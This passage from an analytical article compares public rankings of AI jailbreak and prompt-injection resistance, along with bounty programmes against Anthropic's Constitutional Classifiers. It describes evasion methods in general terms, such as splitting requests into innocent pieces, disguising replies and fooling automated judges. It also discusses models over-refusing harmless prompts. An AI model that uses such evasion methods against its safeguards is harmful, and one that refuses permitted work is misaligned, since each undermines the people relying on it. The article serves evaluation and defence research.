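The ranking of models is probably more stable than the attack success rates. Most models in the late-2025 contest had between 130 and 160 attackers, and attacks on the models with more attackers did not have clearly higher success rates. The organisers also gave each participant a different set of anonymous names for the models, so that people wouldn't all start with the same one.

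A contest's timing can raise or lower the measured rate of successful attacks. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 contest near its end, after participants had spent weeks refining their attacks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its rate. A deadline can also reduce the number of scenarios broken. In the late-2025 contest, breaks rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, and participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of 37 scenarios, and that count would probably have grown in a longer contest.

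Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their attack success rates an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Their reason is that participants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, but the rates also include beginners' failed attempts, so a skilled attacker could exceed them even with less information.

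Gray Swan keeps the tracker's test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are fair. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read a list of supposedly harmful requests to find that some were harmless. Attacks that come from contests are also not fully private. After the late-2025 contest, the organisers gave participating laboratories the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models. A laboratory that trains on these may improve more on the resulting benchmark than against new attacks.

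### Gray Swan's customers

Gray Swan earns money from companies whose models it ranks. Forbes lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance among the laboratories Gray Swan serves. On its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, Gray Swan offers developers test results they can cite in their own safety documents. Developers also help pay for contests. Reflection is co-sponsoring a Gray Swan prize contest in which its own model, Beam, is a target, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*.

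The launch announcement separates this work from the tracker. Gray Swan states that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control over the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. These measures should stop a developer from buying a better score, but Gray Swan still has an interest in keeping its customers. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

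Gray Swan has a commercial interest in bad results as well. According to Forbes, it uses contest data to train Shade and Cygnal, a product that filters a model's inputs and outputs. Companies are more likely to buy a filter if they believe models are easy to break. The tracker's change log also lists a prompt-injection result for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)", so the company apparently scores a version it has modified itself.

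Gray Swan developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Nvidia came last on the prompt injection benchmark, which is some evidence against favouritism, though that benchmark isn't one of the 12. The British and American government institutes received the full data from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, so they could recompute its rates. Anyone may reuse the published results, but readers of the tracker have to trust Gray Swan about what its private items contain.

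## Three public rankings of safeguards in 2026

Three public rankings of AI safeguards released in 2026 each used a different unit. In May, Cisco published a ranking based on attack success rates. In July, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ranked models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. In December, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a score that also counts wrongful refusals. No formula converts one unit into another, so readers can compare only the order in which the rankings place the models.

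### Cisco's single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and an average of 466 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could answer a refusal by rephrasing the request, adopting a persona or escalating gradually. This table gives the attack success rates for nine of the 15.

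| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.0% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models' ranking changed along with their failure rates when the tests moved from single prompts to conversations. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest failure rates on single prompts, but nine models did better than it in conversations. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on nearly the same number of single prompts, about 685 and 683, but in conversations Grok had the highest failure rate of the 15 models and Nova had the lowest.

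The conversation rates are the percentage of attacks that succeeded, not the percentage of conversations. The 6,986 attacks came from 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 each. Each "conversation" was probably one goal that the attacker pursued with about five strategies, since Conley and Chang analyse five main strategies and most topics got five attacks per model. They don't report how many conversations contained at least one success. For GPT-5.4, that share could be as low as 25% if the successes fell in the same conversations, and it would be about 74% if every attack had the same, independent chance of success.

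GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% on single prompts to 24.7% in conversations can't safely be attributed to the extra turns. Nova Micro's rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9% between the same two tests. An attacker in a conversation can always send the single prompt and stop there, so a competent one pursuing the same goals should do at least as well as the single prompt. The fall must therefore come from a difference in the goals, the wording or the attacker's skill. Cisco's team had chosen the single prompts partly because they were known to succeed often, and Conley and Chang list different topics for the two tests. Those differences could also have affected GPT-5.4's rate. The results do support Conley and Chang's narrower claim that a model's rate on single prompts is a poor guide to how well it resists attacks in conversations.

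The comparison between the two Grok settings is cleaner because the model and the tests stayed the same. Turning reasoning on cut the attack success rate from 88.3% to 43.5% in conversations and from 34.1% to 24.0% on single prompts. A company that buys a product built on Grok may not know which setting it uses. Cisco's test included no harmless requests, so it can't show whether reasoning made Grok better at recognising attacks or just more likely to refuse any request. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) uses both harmful and harmless prompts to distinguish these effects.

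The rates also count very different failures equally. Among the conversation topics, attacks succeeded 61% of the time on murder and 48% on branded content. Conley and Chang took the verdicts from Cisco's existing records without rechecking them, and they give no error rates for the judge. Small gaps between models mean little. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had conversation rates of 11.2% and 13.5%, but with about 466 attacks each, the margin of error is roughly three points either way, even if every attack was independent.

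Cisco sells AI security products and hosts its public leaderboard on the website of one of them, AI Defense. The study tested models without the system prompts, filters and other layers that companies usually add. SC Media quotes its conclusion that the security perimeter "has to move outside the model", to runtime guardrails, monitoring and red-teaming. This may well be good advice, but Cisco sells the kinds of products it recommends. Chang was more measured in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that guardrails reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

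Cisco recommends manual review for any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 points, which applies to eight of the 15 models. This recommendation needs some care because it depends only on the gap between the rates. Nova 2 Lite is one of the eight despite having the lowest conversation rate, while a model that failed 80% of both tests would not be flagged.

### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

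FAR.AI's ranking covers a narrower and more serious kind of failure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for universal jailbreaks in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew 1,000 of these attacks at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

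Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least four, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, they tried it on the domain's full set of 72. Half of the 72 ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, and the other half openly state a harmful purpose. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%).

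| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The counts include any attack that was universal in at least one domain. The expert attacks worked far more often than the random ones, but mostly on the same weak points. Someone with that red-teamer's knowledge would need on average fewer than two attempts to build an attack on Grok 4.5 and just over two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The predecessors of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. Grok 4.5 was no clear improvement on Grok 4.3. It had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where expert attacks had produced ten on Grok 4.3, but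 random search produced more overall on Grok 4.5.

Cost is an attractive unit because it combines how often attacks work with how much each attempt costs, which an attack success rate leaves out. But the estimate uses each developer's prices. If a developer doubled its price per query, the measured cost of a jailbreak would double without the model becoming any safer.

The judge's errors make the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini score each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses to check its scores. The judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that miss rate, an attack that worked on all 72 requests would get credit for about 55, only one more than the 54 it needs.

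In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would be credited with only about 48 successes and would usually fall below the threshold. The paper reports no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, and the judge's misses may partly explain this for Grok and Gemini. However, the miss rate could be lower for the strongest attacks than in the labelled sample, which included many weak ones, and ten attacks did reach the threshold on Grok 4.3. The zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI look more reliable, because people who read 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no real success that the judge had missed.

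FAR.AI's publicity is less precise than its paper. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a post on its website, claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". But $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and no attack was universal in biology. The post also gives a cost of $24 for cyber, which it presents as Grok's weakest domain. The paper's fuller estimate, which gives less credit to borderline attacks and near-duplicates, puts cyber at $206, the highest cost among the four domains where Grok failed.

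### What "above $14,200" means

The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. When a search finds none, this average is undefined, so Timm and colleagues give a lower bound.

A reader could easily take $14,200 for the amount that FAR.AI spent without success. In that case the bound would be much lower. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate per dollar, with a mean cost of m dollars each. The chance of finding none after spending S dollars is

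e^(−S/m).

Setting this to 5% gives m ≈ S/3, which is the 3/n rule with dollars in place of attempts. Spending $14,200 on a search that found nothing would show, at 95% confidence, only that the mean cost is above about $4,700. But according to the paper's appendix, the $14,200 already includes this correction, so dividing by three again would be a mistake. Under the same simple model, which is not in the paper, a bound of $14,200 requires spending about $42,600 on a search that finds nothing.

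Even so, the $14,200 figure is a lower bound on the average cost of finding a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues overstate this when they write that if a jailbreak exists, an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much to find it. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker would have a 7% chance of success within the first $1,000 and an even chance within about $9,800.

The bound is also less precise than it looks. The paper gives the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, although the price of a query differs between models. It also gives the same figure for two kinds of attacker, one who tries each attack on eight requests and pays for a full test of 103 only if the attack looks promising, and one who pays for all 103 every time. Under the paper's formula, the second attacker's search costs about 13 times as much as the first's when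 almost no attacks pass the first check. The $14,200 therefore looks like a common ceiling rather than an estimate specific to Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

This affects FAR.AI's headline claim that costs vary by more than a hundredfold, which compares a plain average of $58 with a bound of $14,200 from a different formula. Under the fuller estimate, an attacker who checks cheaply first would pay $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, again leaving out biology. An attacker who tests everything in full would pay $719 to $954 on Grok and roughly $1,900 to $6,200 on Gemini. The $14,200 bound is about twice the cost in Gemini's most expensive domain. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried.

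The counts are stronger evidence than the dollar figures. None of the 1,000 random attacks succeeded on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so by the 3/n rule fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal on either model, compared with 1.8% on Gemini and 6.3% on Grok. For the 500 expert attacks, the bound is 0.6%, compared with 46% on Gemini and 77% on Grok. The attacks share many of their parts, so they carry less information than independent ones, but no plausible correction for this would close such a wide gap.

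All these figures apply only to the kinds of attack tried. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because running them for every request would have been too expensive. Adaptive attacks broke most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues retested, so the bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may not hold against such attacks.

FAR.AI acknowledges this limit in its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the ranking. To meet Version 1.0, a model needs reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting dangerous help. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't make a model secure. Failing is much more informative, because the techniques are largely public and other developers already block them. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. It has ties to the industry,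 since it tests models for frontier developers before release, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*.

### Counting wrongful refusals

A system that refused every request would top both rankings, because neither scores the answers to harmless requests. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is an attempt to fix this. According to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. Four of its five tests are adapted from public benchmarks. Artificial Analysis built the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used.

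The harmless requests have to resemble the harmful ones. A crude filter that blocks any message that names a poison would let through every question about cooking and look perfectly helpful. One of the five tests comes from FORTRESS, a benchmark that pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. In the example from Scale AI's *Fortress*, the harmful prompt asks for a plan to repeat a crime and the harmless one asks for a historical account of it. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a later version that adapts prompts to another country, describes harmless partners that share keywords with the attack but have a clearly innocent purpose, so a filter that reacts to keywords will block both.

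Scale AI reports a risk score and an over-refusal score for each model. For the risk score, three model judges answer four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains particular harmful content, and the score is the average percentage of "yes" answers. The over-refusal score is the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that the model declines. The models in this table are old, but their results show what the over-refusal score adds. The last row is hypothetical.

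| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version | 61.7 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |
| A system that refuses everything | 0 | 100% |

Scale AI ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3 joint first because their results against attacks were too close to separate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused nearly three times as many harmless prompts as o3, so o3 was better for most purposes.

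A model can have a lower risk score without refusing more harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by only one or two refusals out of 500 harmless prompts, yet Gemini's risk score was more than twice as high. Claude Opus 4 was evidently better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Combining two rates into one score hides some of this. Suppose refusals of harmful requests get two-thirds of the weight in a weighted average. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90, the same as a model with 90% on both. A company whose customers almost never ask for anything harmful would do better with the second model, which wrongly refuses half as often. Under the same weights, a system that refuses everything would score 67, while a model that answers every harmless request but refuses only 45% of harmful ones would score 63. A harmonic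 mean would rank the system that refuses everything last, because it is zero whenever either rate is zero. Buyers should therefore look at both rates as well as the combined score.

A low refusal rate can also mislead. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests models on 141 biology research prompts, where a researcher would want few refusals. It adds 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time, because otherwise a model with no safeguards would look ideal.

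It also matters whether a refusal comes from the model or from the developer's filter. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which covers 61 routine biology tasks and 46 red-team ones, found that for most combinations of model and software, the filter blocked more requests than the model declined. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, so these filters count towards the score. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. The index therefore measures only the model when the weights are open, and a company that adds a filter could get much better or worse results.

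The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as child abuse, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. It omits topics like bias and privacy, where the right answer depends on judgement or context. This avoids much of the problem that Chouldechova and colleagues found, where lists of supposedly harmful requests included harmless ones. Artificial Analysis developed the list of risks behind the index with Nvidia and Microsoft, both of which make models, and its other supporters include Cisco, Scale and Gray Swan. Agreement between the index and those companies' own rankings would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between independent rankings.

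### Where the rankings agree

Cisco and FAR.AI tested no models in common, so their results can be compared only by developer. Both found models from xAI and Google much easier to jailbreak than models from Anthropic. Cisco found this with both single prompts and conversations, and FORTRESS's older results for Google and Anthropic point the same way. The pattern holds across several generations of models, different judges and different lists of requests, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one test.

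The evidence on OpenAI is less consistent. GPT-5.4 was in the middle of Cisco's conversation results, while GPT-5.6 Sol matched the best model in FAR.AI's tests. The newer model may be better defended, or the gap may come from what was tested. FAR.AI tested weapons and hacking, where Timm and colleagues say developers have put most of their effort, while Cisco's prompts also covered hate speech and profanity. Nobody has run both tests on the same model, so either explanation could account for the change.

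The ranking doesn't hold for other kinds of failure. Google's Gemini 4 models resisted prompt injection best on Gray Swan's tracker, according to iAfrica, although they are newer than the models FAR.AI tested.

Counting wrongful refusals changes the ranking again. *aiXamine* (2026), a broad evaluation of language models, puts Gemini 3 and Grok 3 among the best at answering harmless prompts, and Claude 3.5 well behind on one of its four tests. Some of Anthropic's lead on jailbreaks may therefore have come with more wrongful refusals, at least in older models. The FORTRESS results for Claude Opus 4 suggest that this problem had become small by 2025. Neither Cisco nor FAR.AI measured wrongful refusals for the models they ranked.

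A company choosing a model for a public chatbot can use Cisco's conversation rates to identify models that need more protection around them. A gap as large as the one between 88% and 11% is a reason to prefer one model or to budget for filters, but a two-point gap is too small to act on. The company should check that it will use the setting Cisco tested. It also shouldn't treat 11% as the chance that a given customer will break its product, because Cisco deliberately chose difficult attacks and left out the company's own safeguards.

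FAR.AI's results matter less to that company, whose customers are unlikely to want help with nerve agents. They matter more to a government agency or a platform that gives the public access to a powerful model, and they are best used to rule models out. Hundreds of universal jailbreaks are a good reason to demand fixes before signing a contract, but finding none shows only that the model passed the easy part of the test.

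The Artificial Analysis index suits a buyer who worries about both kinds of error, as long as the buyer's ordinary requests resemble the harmless ones in the tests. A chemical supplier or security firm, whose customers routinely ask about dangerous subjects for good reasons, would learn more by running a few hundred of its own past requests through each model and counting the refusals.

None of these choices does much for public safety if models with weaker safeguards stay on the market. An attacker whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can switch to Grok 4.5, and FAR.AI bases its case for a common minimum standard on that possibility.

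## Thousands of expert hours against Anthropic's classifiers

FAR.AI measured the difficulty of a jailbreak in dollars, but developers more often report how many hours people spent looking for one. The best-known example is the testing of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reported that testers had attacked a prototype for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, Anthropic invited the public to attack what was probably a later version, and participants found a universal jailbreak within a week.

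### Filters trained from a written list

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each item. The team then translates and paraphrases these examples, rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, and uses them to train two classifiers. One classifies the user's message, and the other scores the reply as the main model writes it and cuts it off once the score passes a threshold. Anthropic can cover a new threat by editing the list and generating new training data.

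Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because its threat model is a novice who wants to make a weapon. Such a person needs help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so an occasional success is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

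Willison was disappointed by this choice of target, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown worrying weaknesses. His objection is strongest for attackers with some training, who could find the remaining answers in textbooks or get them from another model.

### The bounty programme

Anthropic invited 405 testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to report flaws. Of these, 183 took an active part over two months. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and looked for one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer all ten. Anthropic described the system's design to them and paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer.

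An automated judge compared each answer with a list of key points that an unprotected model tended to give. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five.

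The judge was easy to fool. Many participants replaced the dangerous terms in a question with harmless ones, or asked for very long answers that were likely to hit some of the key points by accident. One such answer scored 8 points out of 12, against an average of 9.2 for the unprotected model, although neither the request nor the answer named the toxin. These errors make it more convincing that no universal jailbreak was found, because even with lenient grading, the judge never passed all ten answers. But they also mean that participants spent some of the hours fooling the judge instead of getting past the filters.

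A method counts as universal only if it gets answers to all ten questions, so a single very resistant question can rule out every method, even one that works on the other nine. Only four reports passed on the most resistant question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

One report at first appeared to unlock all ten. Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the output filter had flagged the reply. Sharma and colleagues left the report out because the filter itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of filters, but an attacker can exploit a failure in any component.

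Sharma and colleagues estimated the participants' hours from usage logs rather than timing them. They divided the logs into equal time slots, counted the slots in which each person sent at least one query, and multiplied by the length of a slot. They chose the slot length that best matched the hours 69 participants had reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so "more than 3,000" is a cautious figure, just below the interval's lower bound. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours in the survey.

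Active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total, or roughly $20 an hour, which is not much for skilled security work. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

### The automated test

Anthropic then trained filters that were less restrictive and needed less computation. They covered only chemical weapons, and Anthropic tested them on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. The filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased the computation required by 23.7%.

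This was a static test, although the team kept some kinds of attack out of the filters' training data. Anthropic's announcement post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports 10,000 prompts, while the paper describes a held-out set of 5,681. On either count, at least 250 prompts got through. No single way of rewriting a request worked on all ten questions, so the automated test produced no universal jailbreak either.

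The 4.4% and the bounty result are therefore evidence about different systems. The team ran one automated test that connected them, using a random 10% of the prompts from the bounty programme. About 16% of these prompts got a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards, 14% from one with ordinary safety training, and 0.5% from one with both safety training and the prototype filters. The 16% is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. Most of their prompts would have been useless to a real attacker even on an unprotected model.

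### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic does not state which filters it used in this demonstration. They were probably the later ones, since the topic matches and the company described the demonstration as a trial before deployment. This table compares it with the bounty programme.

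| | Bounty programme | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably the later, less restrictive version |
| Questions | Ten, on four types of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Participants | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Largest prize | $15,000 per report | $20,000 |
| Feedback | One retry per report, for most of the programme | Automated verdicts during the attack |
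| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four methods universal and another borderline, because the borderline one needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some others. The other two participants got detailed answers to all eight questions with methods that did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. The filters therefore failed once if only universal jailbreaks count, and four times if every participant who passed all eight questions counts.

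The 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so it apparently excludes anyone who tried that question and failed.

The later filters may well have been weaker than the prototype, which refused almost half of all requests, but chance could also explain the difference in results. If participants in both tests found universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of one per 3,700 hours, the chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or 28%. By the 3/n rule, the bounty programme had shown only that a universal jailbreak took more than about 1,600 hours on average to find, and the demonstration's result is consistent with that.

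The constant rate is doubtful. All four successes came at the end of the week, which suggests that people were building on what they had learned. If so, total hours are a poor guide, because 100 people who each work 30 hours may never find an attack that takes one person 100 hours to develop.

Feedback makes each hour of testing more productive. Participants in the demonstration learned from an automated judge whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. The judge mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question, but most people ran it again.

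Penalties for failed attempts also matter. Participants in the demonstration averaged nearly 900 chats each, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. The company says that on a live service it could investigate users who keep triggering the filters and fix weaknesses once it found them. In the bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only after the filters had blocked at least three of their queries, so a few blocks evidently didn't end anyone's access. If a company bans accounts after ten blocked queries, attackers must succeed before their tenth block or keep opening accounts. The hours recorded in tests without bans therefore understate the effort an attacker would need against a company that bans accounts.

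Rewards have the opposite effect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the bounty paid out for answers at least half as detailed as the unprotected model's, and that participants with better incentives might have found more powerful attacks. Someone who expects to gain more than $20,000 from a jailbreak could also keep working past the week.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has since tested the design much harder. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past the original pair of filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model disguise its reply to look harmless to a filter that had not seen the request. The researchers replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the request.

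The exchange classifier took a lot of compute to run, so Anthropic added a first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to it. In the production version, the first stage is a simple calculation on the main model's internal signals, which adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system combines both stages' scores to decide whether to block the reply.

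All four designs went through bounty programmes with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to at least six of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

| Design | Queries from testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that unlocked all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
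| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The result in the first row supersedes the one from January 2025. Testers broke a newer implementation of the same two-filter design four times and reported needing an average of only 27 hours each. The universal attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours, almost four times the average that participants in the original bounty programme spent, so many of them probably stopped long before they could have found a similar attack.

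Cunningham and colleagues compare the designs by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, which fell from 0.019 for the original design to 0.005 for the production version. The production figure is based on a single vulnerability in 198,000 queries, and a system no better than the original would yield one or none in that many queries about 12% of the time. The three newer designs together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the original, which is better evidence of an improvement. The rate also depends on how testers search, because a tester who automates the search and sends ten times as many queries for each success makes the system look ten times as robust.

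Anthropic changed the bounty rules for the last two designs. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal attacks and less for partial ones, gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes, and replaced four of the eight questions. Most of these changes should have helped the testers, which makes the lower rates more impressive, but the new questions could have made the task easier or harder.

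Tests of the two-stage design give the clearest evidence that a result of "none found" depends on the attackers and their methods. Participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the programme then found several in the same design, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention the experts' success only in a footnote, but it is at least as informative as the bounty result. They report no comparable expert success against the production version, which had about 1,736 hours of testing.

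Whether the production version withstood every universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find and unlocked at least six of the eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "a majority of target queries". This vulnerability would meet that definition, but their headline claim is that no attack unlocked all eight.

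Even a successful attack can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without an attack. Under two attacks of the kind that beat the original filters, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could develop methods that reduce accuracy less.

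The practical gains are easier to establish. The production version uses about a fortieth of the compute of the first exchange classifier, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic over a month. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own newer implementation of the old design had already reached 0.073%, so most of the drop in refusals came before the new design.

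### How long the UK institute's experts need

The UK AI Security Institute works with developers to test their safeguards, and it measures effort by how long its own experts take to break them. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, on the later one.

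Part of that increase arose because the 10-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, while the seven-hour attack was new. The 10 minutes exclude the time somebody else spent discovering the vulnerability, so the ratio would have been smaller if the tester had needed to find it. The result still shows progress, because the later system evidently had no known weakness that the expert could exploit as quickly.

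The UK AI Security Institute had by then found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the best defended. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts later found one for GPT-5.5 that got forbidden help with every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 records that the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, and that some took only hours to develop.

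FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with this, because OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks the institute reported before release, and FAR.AI did not use adaptive attacks. But the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar methods, so FAR.AI's result is weak evidence that the released model would resist a skilled team.

Jailbreak times also vary widely within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. Developers have put most of their effort into biology, and biological misuse may be easier to defend against because fewer harmless requests resemble the harmful ones. A time measured for biological misuse therefore shouldn't be used to describe the whole model.

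More capable models are not necessarily harder to break. Using data from the spring 2025 agent contest, the UK AI Security Institute found that models' scores on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack. It attributes improvements in resistance mainly to companies' efforts to defend their models. Attackers can also put effort into their methods, and in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

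### Effort as a measure

If the same team, working under the same rules, needs more hours to break each new version, that is good evidence that the safeguards have become stronger, at least against the attacks the team knows. A team with different tools may need a different amount of time, as the experts who broke the two-stage design demonstrated.

Hours from different teams are much harder to combine because the teams count them differently. The institute's seven hours are what experts who succeeded spent. Anthropic's 4,720 hours are the total for everyone in the programme, nearly all of it from people who never came close to succeeding. Both kinds of figure exist for the production version of the classifiers. The person who found the high-risk vulnerability spent 30 hours, and all the participants together spent 1,736. Comparing the institute's seven hours with Anthropic's 1,736 would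 greatly exaggerate the difference between the systems.

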